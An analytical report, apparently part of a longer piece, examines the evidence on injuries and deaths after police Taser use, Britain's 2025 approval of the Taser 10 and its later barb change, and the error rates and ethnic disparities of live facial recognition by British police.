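MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009), in *The effect of less-lethal weapons on injuries in police use-of-force events*, analysed 24,380 uses of force by officers from 12 departments. They compared cases with and without a CED, adjusting for the circumstances and each department's restrictions on the weapon. The odds of injury to the suspect were 65 per cent lower with a CED and 69 per cent lower with pepper spray, according to a National Institute of Justice summary, *Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (2009).

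A 65 per cent fall in the odds means a smaller fall in the risk. If 40 in every 100 suspects are injured without a CED, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Cutting the odds by 65 per cent gives 0.23, or about 19 injured suspects in every 100, so the risk roughly halves.

It is less clear whether CEDs protected officers. The paper's abstract reports lower odds of injury for them too, but the institute's summary reports no relationship.

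Statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between Taser cases and hands-on cases. An officer can fire a Taser from several metres away, but may end up wrestling with someone who has already grabbed them. Some of the extra injuries in hands-on cases may therefore come from the situation rather than the choice of force.

MacDonald and colleagues also compared two departments, which the National Institute of Justice identifies as Orlando and Austin, before and after they adopted CEDs. This comparison avoids the problem because it includes every case in which the departments used force. In Orlando, injuries to suspects fell by more than 50 per cent and injuries to officers by 60 per cent. In Austin, injuries to suspects fell by 30 per cent and injuries to officers by 25 per cent. These are large improvements, though other changes in policing during those years may have contributed.

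Results from individual agencies varied much more. In Miami-Dade, the odds of injury to a suspect were almost 90 per cent lower when officers used a CED. In Seattle they were 48 per cent lower, while in Richland County, South Carolina, the CED made no detectable difference. One reason may be that officers had different alternatives. Miami-Dade did not issue pepper spray, so CEDs were compared mostly with hands-on force. Richland County's deputies carried spray, which reduced the odds of injury by almost 70 per cent.

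Injury rates also depend on what counts as an injury. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) points out that MacDonald and colleagues did not count puncture wounds from CED probes. This is defensible, because a successful shot often breaks the skin and counting every puncture would hide differences in more serious harm. But someone with two probe wounds could still be counted as uninjured.

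### Following up people who faced a CED

Most of these studies relied on police officers' records of injuries. In *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons* (Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues, 2009), doctors instead reviewed both police and medical records. The study covered every CED use against a criminal suspect at six American agencies over 36 months, involving 1,201 people.

The researchers classed three people's injuries as significant (0.25 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.7 per cent). Two had bleeding or other injuries inside the skull after falling, and one had rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Everyone else had mild injuries or none. Probe punctures made up 83 per cent of the mild injuries.

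Two other people died in custody. Nielsen and colleagues report that one collapsed five minutes after the CED exposure and the other after 20 minutes. Medical examiners did not find that the CED had caused or contributed to either death, so the three significant injuries do not include them. Counting them would raise the rate to 0.4 per cent.

The study is good evidence that serious injury is uncommon after officers use a CED. Because it had no comparison group, it cannot show whether the same people would have fared better if officers had used pepper spray or kept talking.

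In *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024) compared CEDs with other weapons across 2,348 incidents from 17 agencies between 2015 and 2019. For each weapon, they estimated what share of people would have died or gone to hospital with an injury if officers had used it in every incident. The table sets these estimates beside the average injury rates from the better-quality studies in Nielsen and colleagues' review.

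| Type of force | Any injury, Nielsen and colleagues | Hospitalised or killed, Petersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 6% | 4% |
| CED | 27% | 13% |
| Physical force | 31% | – |
| Baton or other impact weapon | 41% | 16% |
| Police dog | 96% | 37% |

The two columns have the same order, with pepper spray safest and dogs most dangerous. The 13 per cent for CEDs is about 50 times the rate of significant injury that Bozeman and colleagues found. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference. Petersen and colleagues used police records, which may count a short emergency department visit as hospitalisation. Bozeman's team looked for injuries that threatened life, needed inpatient treatment or caused lasting disability.

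The averages also cover widely varying results. In the 19 studies that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed, the injury rate after CED use ranged from zero to 75.6 per cent. In some studies, it was unclear whether drawing the weapon counted as a use. In at least one, an injury counted against every type of force used in the incident, regardless of which type had caused it. The reviewers called the evidence weak and recommended that doctors examine everyone exposed to police force. Denmark's trial came close to doing this for people hit by a Taser.

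### Who counts the deaths

The National Institute of Justice's panel considered nearly 300 deaths that followed CED use. It examined only 22 in detail, partly because complete records were hard to obtain, and focused on cases where the death certificate mentioned the CED. It concluded that CEDs do not cause or contribute to most of the deaths that follow their use.

The panel did not challenge any official ruling on cause of death. Most of the original investigations had already ruled out the CED as a cause, so the panel's conclusion partly repeats theirs. A shorter summary from the National Institute of Justice makes the review sound more thorough than it was by saying that the panel reviewed and confirmed the findings in 300 deaths.

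The panel had medical reasons to doubt that electricity had directly stopped the heart in most cases. Ventricular fibrillation usually makes someone collapse almost at once, but most of these deaths came minutes or hours after the shock. In one study of people who collapsed within 15 minutes of a shock, only four of the 56 whose heart rhythm was known had fibrillation, and only one of those four had collapsed within a minute. Fibrillation can become a flat line before anyone records the rhythm, so the study may have missed some cases, but the timing is still good evidence against a direct electrical cause in many of these deaths.

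A shock could also contribute to a death through stress, as the jury found in Jordon Begley's case. The panel judged this stress comparable to the stress of other parts of a struggle with police. It also acknowledged a few deaths with no known significant risk factor other than the shock, and warned that most deaths after CED use involved repeated or prolonged discharges.

The panel put the risk of death in an incident involving a CED at no more than 0.25 per cent, whatever the cause of death. It cited Bozeman and colleagues, but their 0.25 per cent was the rate of significant injury. Two of the 1,201 people in their study died, a rate of 0.17 per cent. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit is about 0.6 per cent, so the study was too small to establish the panel's ceiling. The ceiling may still be right, since the British medical committee's figure of 17 deaths in more than 13,000 discharges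 is a rate of about 0.13 per cent.

Reuters found many more deaths in a 2017 investigation, which Carrier Management (2017) reprinted. It identified more than 1,000 people who had died after police shocked them with a Taser. Reuters obtained official cause-of-death rulings for 712 of them, and 153 of these rulings listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. Gizmodo reported that Axon, the manufacturer, accepted responsibility for only 24 deaths, all from falls or fires.

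The three totals count different deaths. The 1,005 include everyone known to have died after a shock, even if the shock did not contribute. The 153 are deaths in which an official thought the Taser had contributed, often along with drugs, heart disease or other force. Axon's 24 exclude any death from the current itself. The manufacturer could influence officials' rulings, because experts it paid were often the first to advise on a Taser death, according to GIJN's *How They Did It*, an account of the Reuters investigation.

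By the end of 2018 Reuters had counted 1,081 deaths. Reuters' *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations* reports that at least 32 per cent of the people who died were Black, compared with 14 per cent of the US population. There is no national count of Taser shocks by race, so it is hard to tell how much of this disparity comes from whom police shock and how much from what happens afterwards.

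*Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024) describes more than 1,000 deaths in one decade that followed police use of Tasers, restraint, blows or other force not meant to kill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that federal mortality data recorded police involvement in at most a third of the deaths that the Associated Press (AP) identified.

The FBI has collected national data on police use of force since 2019, but agencies take part voluntarily. They report incidents in which someone dies or suffers serious bodily injury, or in which an officer fires a gun at or towards a person. They do not have to report a Taser shock that leaves only puncture wounds. The data therefore come from incident reports rather than use reports, and do not include the total number of shocks needed to calculate a death rate.

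### How injuries can fall while deaths accumulate

The injury studies and the death counts can both be right. One reason is that the risk per use can fall while the number of uses rises. Suppose that police in a city use force 1,000 times a year and injure 300 people. After they get Tasers, the injury rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent, but they use force 1,600 times a year, so they injure 320 people.

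This did not happen in Orlando or Austin, where average monthly injuries fell. But the National Institute of Justice had reason to worry about overuse. Agencies with CEDs used them four to five times as often as pepper spray, and researchers heard comments hinting at a "lazy cop" syndrome, in which officers reach for the weapon instead of resolving a conflict by talking. Nielsen and colleagues point out that using CEDs more freely in low-risk cases could alone lower the injury rate, because people in those cases were less likely to get hurt anyway.

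Most recorded injuries are minor, so a weapon that prevents many bruises could reduce total injuries even if it occasionally kills someone. If one shock in 5,000 caused a death, a study of 1,201 people would probably include no deaths, but half a million shocks would cause about 100.

Experiments cannot easily measure the risk that CEDs pose to people who are ill, exhausted from a fight or high on cocaine, because researchers cannot ethically shock them. Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues (2021), in *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, reviewed the medical literature and found no proof that CEDs directly harm vulnerable people or that they are safe for them. Officers often cannot tell who is vulnerable. Michael Mears, whom Los Angeles police shocked repeatedly in 2014, had an enlarged heart, according to VOA. Of the 750 deaths for which Reuters eventually obtained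 autopsy information, 245 involved people with existing heart problems.

### Excited delirium

The CED figures can also omit deaths because officials attribute them to something else. For example, a man who has taken cocaine might fight with officers and stop breathing after they shock him, hold him down and handcuff him. One medical examiner might attribute the death to cocaine and another to cocaine, restraint and the Taser together, even if they agree on what happened.

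A third might have chosen "excited delirium", a label for extreme agitation, unusual strength, apparent insensitivity to pain and often a high body temperature. The National Institute of Justice's panel gave it a chapter in 2011. It acknowledged criticism of the term but considered the behaviour and medical conditions well recognised. It put the overall death rate at about 10 per cent, and thought that some people with very high temperatures were likely to die whatever the police did.

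The American College of Emergency Physicians recognised excited delirium in 2009. Both the college and the National Association of Medical Examiners distanced themselves from the concept in 2023, according to ABC News' *Takeaways from AP's investigation into fatal police encounters involving injections of sedatives*. The medical examiners' association had helped direct the panel's study, whose 2011 report accepted the concept.

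Severely agitated people can still be in medical danger, and police force does not explain every death once attributed to excited delirium. But an examiner who used the label could treat the struggle as a symptom of the person's condition and leave out what the officers did. AP reporter Reese Dunklin told PBS that officials cited the police as causing or contributing to only about half of the deaths in the AP's cases, and that some of the others had been put down to excited delirium. Older studies that relied on such rulings may therefore have undercounted deaths to which a CED contributed.

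### The City of London experiment

Most of the American studies examined incidents in which officers had already used force. But carrying a Taser might also change how often officers use force. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect*, tested this in the City of London, the capital's financial district. Its police force was the first in England and Wales to try giving Tasers to frontline officers more widely.

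Between June 2016 and June 2017, the researchers randomly chose 400 frontline shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. The University of Cambridge reported that 5,981 incidents occurred during the study.

| | Taser shifts compared with shifts without Tasers |
|---|---|
| Use of force by officers carrying a Taser | 48% higher |
| Use of force by their colleagues without one | 19% higher |
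| Use of force by all officers | 23% higher |
| Assaults on officers | 6 compared with 3 |
| Complaints | 5 compared with 9 |

"Use of force" here included handcuffing and restraint, so the increase may not have involved much violence. Officers drew the Taser only nine times all year and shocked someone twice.

The researchers attributed the results to the "weapons effect", a finding from psychology experiments that the sight of a weapon can make people more aggressive. On this account, some suspects saw the Taser as a threat and became hostile, and officers then responded with more force. Barak Ariel, who led the study, argued that the police were probably not starting the trouble, because injuries to suspects and complaints had not increased.

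The Police Federation rejected the conclusion, according to PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. The Federation called the number of assaults "tiny" and said dispatchers send officers with Tasers to more dangerous incidents. It also argued that the City of London Police was too unusual to represent other forces, since it had fewer than 700 officers, few of whom worked on the front line.

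The Federation was right about the assaults. If each of the nine assaults had been equally likely to fall on either type of shift, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance about half the time. The difference in complaints could easily be due to chance too.

Its point about dispatchers is a good objection to the 48 per cent figure. The researchers randomised shifts, not incidents, so officers with Tasers may have faced more dangerous people than the average officer on other shifts. But if dispatchers had only moved dangerous calls from one officer to another, the colleagues without Tasers should have had easier calls and used less force, and they used 19 per cent more. The 23 per cent increase for all officers is therefore the most reliable estimate, because it compares whole shifts regardless of who attended which incident.

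The cause of the increase is less certain than the increase itself. Officers with a Taser nearby may have felt safer and stepped in sooner, or recorded minor force more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. The absence of extra complaints does not rule out either explanation, since people may not complain about ordinary handcuffing. The researchers proposed hiding the Taser from view, which would also help test their theory. If force remained higher with the weapon concealed, the sight of it could not be the main cause.

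The results might also differ elsewhere, such as in a busy force whose officers regularly face knives, and the Federation was right to ask for caution. But the unusual location cannot explain the difference between the two sets of shifts, because both took place there.

Reports of Taser use alone would not have shown this effect. They would have recorded nine uses and two discharges, suggesting that officers barely needed the weapon during the year they carried it. Most of the additional force involved other tactics, and even a complete record of those would not have revealed the increase without a comparison to shifts when officers had no Taser.

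Much of the American research measured injuries per use of force. An increase in the use of force like London's would lower that rate even if the number of injuries stayed the same. With 23 per cent more uses, the rate would fall by about 19 per cent.

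## Approval and later modification of the Taser 10 in Britain

The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2025), approved the Taser 10 on 2 October 2025, allowing any police force in England and Wales to buy it. No pilot came first, whereas Danish police tried the weapon in three districts before their government decided on a national rollout. The evidence at the time came from laboratories, training exercises and a few reports from abroad, so SACMILL, the medical committee, could not learn much of what it wanted to know until the weapon was in use and being monitored.

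### How approval works

Since January 2020, the Home Secretary has had to approve every new less-lethal weapon system and every significant change to an existing one. The rule followed an inquiry into Greater Manchester Police's fatal shooting of Anthony Grainger. According to WiredGov's *Armed policing code strengthened in response to Grainger Inquiry* (2020), the inquiry found that the force was using CS gas canisters without ministerial approval. The College of Policing's *Code of Practice on Armed Policing* (2020) has medical advisers assess the whole weapon system, which for SACMILL includes training, storage and the way officers use the device.

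Police chiefs have their own three-stage process, which the government's defence laboratory, Dstl (2025), describes. They first write down what they want the weapon to achieve, then how it must perform and what evidence would show this. Finally, they decide whether the evidence is good enough. They accept the manufacturer's information or officers' opinions for some requirements but need independent tests for others.

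The police chiefs should ideally finish their assessment before SACMILL begins its own, but testing delays made the two overlap. Omega Research Foundation's *Taser 10* (2025), by a group that monitors police weapons, dates the start of the assessment to June 2022. Testing paused in November 2023 because of problems with the device, and technical tests continued until July 2025.

Refusing approval would also have been awkward because Axon is the only supplier of these weapons to British police and withdraws older models as it introduces new ones. Police forces already relied on some devices that the company no longer fully supported.

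### What changed

| | Taser X2 and Taser 7 | Taser 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Up to two pairs, one pair per trigger pull | Up to ten, one per trigger pull |
| Gap between probes | Depends on cartridge angle and distance | Depends on where the officer aims |
| Clothing | Current can jump a small gap to the skin | At least two darts must embed in skin |
| Maximum range | 7.6 metres | 13.7 metres, but officers learn a practical limit of 10 |
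| Warning display | Crackling electric arc | Strobe light and electronic sound |
| Contact mode (drive-stun) | Yes | No |

The ten probes in a full magazine can form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), but if the first eight fail to embed, only one pair remains. Near the muzzle, a Taser 10 probe has 18 per cent more kinetic energy than a Taser 7 probe and 118 per cent more than an X2 probe.

Experience with earlier models is most useful for judging the Taser 10's electrical current. Independent tests found that its pulses were broadly similar to those of earlier models, and confirmed that only one pair of probes carries each pulse, however many are in the body. With three or more probes in the body, the rate can reach about 45 pulses a second, roughly the same as a Taser 7 with both cartridges connected. SACMILL therefore expected no new electrical risks.

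The length of a shock may be different, though. The five-second cycle begins when the officer fires the second probe and restarts with every later shot. If the first two probes connect and the officer fires again three seconds later, the shock could last eight seconds without anyone deliberately extending it. In an Axon-sponsored study, five of 22 volunteers shocked through probes in the back stopped breathing throughout an eight-second discharge. Two volunteers fainted at the end. SACMILL asked to be told if either effect proved common in police use.

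Injury records from earlier Tasers are less useful for predicting wounds from Taser 10 probes. At 7.6 metres, a Taser 10 probe carries 3.4 times the energy of a Taser 7 probe. The dart is about 11 millimetres long, similar to earlier ones, but the rubber absorber behind it can compress on impact and expose up to 15 millimetres. SACMILL warned that this could cause more life-threatening injuries, particularly to the skull, chest, abdomen and major blood vessels. Young children are at greater risk because their skulls and body walls are thinner.

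The new design also makes the use statistics harder to compare. An officer has to fire a Taser 10 at least twice to incapacitate someone, so almost every successful discharge would count as a repeated firing. The strobe and sound also need their own category because they replace the arc.

### The evidence before approval

Dstl used X2 records to estimate how many probes officers would have to fire. It looked at how often the upper probe had reached skin rather than lodging in clothing, and assumed that no probe would miss. An officer would need to fire about four probes in summer, and six in winter when people wear thicker clothes, for a 95 per cent chance of embedding two.

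If each dart independently has a chance p of embedding, the chance that at least two of n darts do so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each probe has an 80 per cent chance of connecting, four probes give a 97 per cent chance of success. If each has a 60 per cent chance, six probes give a 96 per cent chance of success.

Two foreign police bodies reported that officers fired an average of 3.3 probes per incident over 44 incidents, and seven or more in five of them. SACMILL called the average broadly in line with Dstl's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. If officers stop firing as soon as two probes embed, an average of 3.3 implies that about 60 per cent of probes embed (2 ÷ 3.3). This figure is rough, because some probes miss and some people give up after one hit. SACMILL thought the Taser 10's more energetic probes might get through clothing better than the X2's, but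 the foreign average does not clearly show this.

To study wounds, the testers fired probes at layers of foam, which represented vulnerable skin, and at cow shoulder blades covered in gelatine and leather, which represented skulls. None of the 20 Taser 10 shots fractured the bone. One dart went through and hooked back on itself, so nobody could remove it by hand, and another left a fragment behind. Fourteen Taser 10 darts buckled, but no X2 darts did in valid tests.

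These models are better for comparing weapons than for predicting injury rates. The body of the X2 probe broke through the artificial skin several times, but Dstl knew of no confirmed case of this happening to a person. Either the probe penetrates the models more easily than it penetrates people, or some injuries went unreported.

In College of Policing testing, officers fired at a median distance of 8.3 metres when an actor advanced from 15 metres away, so they did use the extra range. That range may lead officers to fire from too far away, because people tend to underestimate distances. Dstl cites a study that put the error at around 30 per cent, which would make someone 14 metres away seem about 10 metres away. At about 15 metres, probes begin to break free of their wires and can hit bystanders.

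The officers also found faults. After Axon revised the handle and software, the College ran two further, smaller trials, in which faults were less frequent but still occurred. A police panel formally accepted the remaining risk. Eight of 27 participants disagreed that the main switch was easy to use. The switch arms the weapon, gives the warning and extends a shock, so a mistake under pressure could matter.

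### What the medical committee asked for

SACMILL made 13 recommendations. Several concerned what should happen after release:

- **Reliability (2).** Police chiefs should monitor faults closely and respond promptly.
- **Distance (4).** The College should consider checking whether training in judging distance works.
- **De-escalation (6).** Reviews should establish whether the longer range really helps officers calm situations.
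- **Switch errors (7).** Forces should monitor officers' experience with the switch.
- **Monitoring (11).** This should be mandatory for at least twelve months. SACMILL must hear immediately of adverse or potentially adverse medical outcomes, and expects a formal report within 18 months of introduction.
- **Children (12).** The government must assess the effects on children's rights.
- **Changes (13).** SACMILL must hear of any substantive change to the system, and its statement must reflect any significant departure from the expected medical effects.

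SACMILL also recommended aiming at the thighs more often, and teaching officers that someone may give up after a single probe.

The deadlines are better than a general promise to monitor the device. Counting from approval, the formal report would be due around April 2027. But no number of injuries or faults would automatically pause sales or send the device back for approval. SACMILL also proposes a weak measure of successful de-escalation, a smaller share of incidents ending in a discharge. That share would also fall if officers drew the Taser more readily.

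### The government's response and the missing scrutiny

Jones told the Commons Home Affairs Committee that independent testing had "produced no concerns", which is hard to reconcile with the buckled darts and the faults. She mentioned that the new probes could make skin wounds more severe, but not SACMILL's warning about life-threatening injuries or its call for mandatory monitoring. The Home Office's *New Taser approved for UK police forces to protect public* went further and said the device had improved safety mechanisms to reduce the risk of injury. In the same announcement, Lucy D'Orsi of the police chiefs' council said that a Taser's presence alone defused danger in 92 per cent of cases. That figure is only the share of reports in which the Taser was not discharged, and all the reports involved earlier models.

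Three weeks later, Jones gave Parliament more detail, which Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025) reproduces. Officers would complete the special form used for new models, and police chiefs and individual forces could review the forms for patterns. The forms would provide data for the monitoring SACMILL wanted, though Jones did not commit to SACMILL's deadlines. She also said that a child rights assessment had informed the approval. SACMILL had not known of one in July, and Omega complained on the day of approval that there had been none. Officials may have carried it out after SACMILL signed its statement, or they may not have told either body about it.

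Oliver Feeley-Sprague, Amnesty's policing expert, sat on the independent group that advises the police chiefs' lead on Tasers. He said that neither he nor the other members had been able to review the testing or medical evidence before the announcement. He told Amnesty International UK that there was "little point having a scrutiny body" that could not see the documents. The Home Office's *Taser 10* (2025) page shows that the main reports came out on 2 October, the day of approval, so outsiders could check the decision but could not influence it.

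His complaint about access is stronger than Amnesty's claim that the barbs are "much longer", because the exposed dart is about the same length as before. Amnesty did welcome the removal of drive-stun.

Omega proposed extra oversight whenever an officer fires more than four probes at one person. Firing that many would be a useful trigger for review, but it should not imply misconduct. If 60 per cent of probes embed, an officer will need more than four about 18 per cent of the time, even with no errors of judgement.

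### Was the new barb a significant change?

Soon after approval, the Home Office had to decide whether a new dart needed separate approval. The dart SACMILL had assessed was round in cross-section and had a single barb, like a fishhook. Axon's replacement was laser-cut, with a rectangular cross-section and more than one barb. The company said the new design made manufacture more consistent and helped the dart stay in its target.

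A new committee, MILLWEC, had already replaced SACMILL in December 2025. Its official page, *Medical Implications of Less-Lethal Weapons Expert Committee*, lists its sponsor as the Home Office, which also approves the weapons the committee assesses. SACMILL's sponsor was the surgeon general at the Ministry of Defence.

The Home Office asked MILLWEC on 20 January 2026 whether the new barb was a "significant change". The chair and five members met on 2 February. Four days later the chair, Charles Deakin (2026), replied in *MILLWEC barb change recommendations letter*. The committee defined a significant change as one that would require a different standard operating procedure. This included any increase in the risk of harm, and any change in the medical care people would need or in how officers trained or deployed the device.

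The main evidence was PA Consulting's *Technical Testing Results Spear Comparison*, which compared 34 shots of each design fired into artificial skin from half a metre away. The new design penetrated 26.7 millimetres on average, 4.1 millimetres deeper than the old one. The body of the probe entered the skin in 47 per cent of shots with the new design and none with the old. The dart and absorber together measure 24 millimetres, so a modest increase in depth pushed the body in much more often.

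MILLWEC unanimously concluded that the change was not significant. It thought the barbs probably held the probe deeper in the skin after impact, rather than making it go deeper. This is plausible because the testers measured how much of the probe was still sticking out after each shot, not the deepest point it had reached. But PA Consulting suggested that the barbs might instead widen the hole, leaving the probe with more energy to go deeper.

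The committee also noted that the old probe marked the artificial skull more often, in 80 per cent of shots compared with 55 per cent for the new one. The testers attributed this difference to the old probe's sharper tip, so it is weak evidence about soft tissue. Average speed and energy were similar, as MILLWEC said, but two of the new probes registered 45 to 90 per cent more energy than average at one distance. The testers could not tell whether these readings were real or a measurement error.

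Earlier tests make MILLWEC's conclusion more reasonable. In the tests that SACMILL had relied on, the body of the old probe entered the artificial skin in 53 per cent of shots, slightly more than the new one did in 2026. The new barb may therefore be no worse than the weapon SACMILL originally assessed. However, the old design's drop from 53 per cent to zero is odd. PA Consulting suggested that the foam might have been harder because the range was about 2°C cooler, or that changes to the device might be responsible.

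The changes to the handle and software also deserved attention. Between the two sets of tests, the handle went from revision D to revision J and the software from version 1.5.3 to 1.6.32, and the testers did not know what had changed. The College had warned that its trial results might not hold for later versions, and Dstl had recommended that police chiefs assess software updates before installation. MILLWEC's advice covered only the barb, but a series of small updates can add up to a different product, as can happen with AI models.

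Its definition also left room for judgement. If any increase in the risk of harm is significant, 4.1 millimetres might be enough. In practice, the committee applied a stricter test and looked for a "clinically meaningful difference". That is sensible, because otherwise almost any alteration could need a minister's approval, but it leaves unclear how much deeper the dart would have had to go to meet it.

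Deakin warned that a lack of operational data had made the assessment difficult. He endorsed SACMILL's recommendations on monitoring and asked for data on injuries to vulnerable parts of the body. A rule about modifications needs such data as well as a definition, because without it "no evidence of a meaningful difference" may only mean that nobody has had the chance to find one.

Even with good reporting, the evidence would take time to collect. If the old dart caused a serious wound in 1 per cent of discharges and the new one in 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 discharges with each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each set of 2,300 is nearly a year's worth of discharges at the current national rate, counting all Taser models. The forms would also have to record which dart the officer had fired, which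 should be possible because each probe carries its own serial number.

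## Live facial recognition by British police

British police also introduced live facial recognition through trials, but no minister has to approve the software the way the Home Secretary approves a new Taser. Each force decides whether to use it and how widely. The legal basis is a mix of common law powers and general laws on data protection, human rights and equality, according to the trade association techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*.

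### How the system works

Before a deployment, police load a watchlist of photographs of people they want to find. Cameras film everyone who walks through one area of a street, and software scores how similar each face is to each photograph. If the highest score reaches a threshold the police have chosen, officers receive an alert, and one of them decides whether to stop the person.

The software can match a passer-by to a photograph of someone else (a false alert) or fail to flag someone on the watchlist who walks past (a missed match). Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alerts but causes more missed matches.

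South Wales Police immediately delete images of people who do not trigger an alert, and they delete alerts within 24 hours, according to Swansea Bay News' *Swansea city centre live facial recognition cameras return on September 26*. They keep the CCTV footage for 31 days. Deleting the images protects privacy but makes errors harder to study.

### Early trials and the Bridges case

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. At that year's Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were false. In the first few years, the force sent officers after people in response to hundreds of incorrect alerts, Bro Radio reported in *Facial recognition tech costs £3.5 million*.

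London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and published an independent review in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they could assess, officers judged 26 credible and managed to stop 22 people, but 14 of the 22 were the wrong person. Officers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but in these trials they missed many of them.

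Only eight of the 42 alerts, or 19 per cent, were verifiably correct. The Met instead divided its errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Fussey and Murray also criticised the Met for mixing research with live policing and thought that a court might well find the deployments unlawful.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought a case against South Wales Police, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, or that scanning Bridges was disproportionate. Police could therefore resume once they had tightened their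 policies and looked into bias, and both forces were using the cameras again by 2022.

### Expansion since 2025

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried mounting cameras on street furniture in Croydon instead of on vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force announced in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5 per cent on the previous year.

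The cameras may have contributed to that fall, but the evidence is weak. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests took only about 100 hours of scanning over six months. The cameras could still have reduced crime by leading to the arrest of wanted people or by deterring offenders. To separate these effects from other changes in Croydon, the Met would need to compare Croydon with similar town centres over the same months.

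The Met then decided to extend fixed cameras to the West End and Soho. The surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026. In November the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to another trial, in which 100 Met officers can scan a person's face with a handheld device. The Met has limited this trial to six months and to trained users, and plans to evaluate it before any wider deployment. The early Taser trials had the same conditions, except that here the force can decide on the next stage itself.

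### Error per face and error per alert

The 2026 column below adds up the 295 entries in the Metropolitan Police's published register of deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The earlier figures come from the force's latest annual report, as described in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* and the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

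| | September 2024 – September 2025 | 6 January – 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces seen | Over 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | – | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |
| False alerts per alert | – | 0.6% |

In 2026, the system wrongly flagged about one in 274,000 of the faces it scanned, and about one in 170 of its alerts were wrong. The error rate per alert matters more when an officer is deciding whether to stop someone, but the Met's register gives only the rate per face, under the heading "False Alert Rate".

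The share of alerts that are false depends partly on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose one passer-by in 100,000 is on the watchlist and the software recognises 89 per cent of people on the watchlist. Among ten million faces, it would raise 89 correct alerts and, at the Met's rate per face, about 37 false ones. Nearly 30 per cent of alerts would then be false, although each passer-by's risk of a false alert would be the same as before.

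The gap between the error rate per face and the error rate per alert was even wider in a trial at London railway stations. By June 2026 British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate was therefore one in 330,000 per face and 100 per cent per alert. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without making an arrest directly from the technology.

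South Wales Police recorded 93 arrests from more than 150 deployments between 2017 and August 2025, at a cost of over £3.5 million, or about £38,000 per arrest. *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales* (Peskett, 2025) also reported that no alert had led to an incorrect intervention in the previous five years, a large improvement on the force's early record. However, the force averaged less than one arrest per deployment, compared with about five for the Met in 2026.

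The Met's error rate per alert may be a little too low, because its officers recorded about 50 alerts in 2026 as true but "unconfirmed". If all of these were wrong, the rate would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent, still far lower than in the early trials. The register also contains typing errors. For example, the Met reported one false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge as 0.00008 per cent instead of 0.008 per cent.

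### Eight Black people among ten false alerts

Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. As with Taser use, the size of the ethnic disparity depends heavily on what the figures are compared with.

Black people make up about 13.5 per cent of London's population. If each false alert were equally likely to fall on any Londoner, the chance that at least eight out of ten would involve Black people would be about one in 260,000. But the Met chooses where to put its cameras, and the crowds there may differ from London's population as a whole. If 30 per cent of passers-by were Black, the chance would be about one in 600. The chance would reach 5 per cent, the conventional cut-off for statistical significance, only if about half of passers-by were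 Black.

This makes it hard to dismiss the imbalance as chance, unless the Met used a very different comparison or several of the alerts had a common cause. But ten cases are too few to measure the disparity. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of false alerts involving Black people is 44 to 97 per cent.

The figures also do not show the cause. The software may be worse at telling Black people apart, or the watchlist may contain a disproportionate number of Black people, which would give a Black passer-by more chances of resembling someone on it. The Met's register does not give the ethnicity of the people flagged, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for the 17 false alerts in 2026.

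### The effect of the threshold

Laboratory tests can measure group differences better, because the testers know who walked past the cameras. In 2022, 401 volunteers (professional extras and police cadets) joined the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, and most walked past the cameras ten times. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used recordings from these deployments to test Corsight's software.

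The laboratory compared the volunteers with about 180,000 custody photographs. It then divided the false alert rates by ten to estimate the results for a watchlist of 18,000, about the size of the Met's. The table applies the same scaling to each group.

| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
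| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 8,300 |
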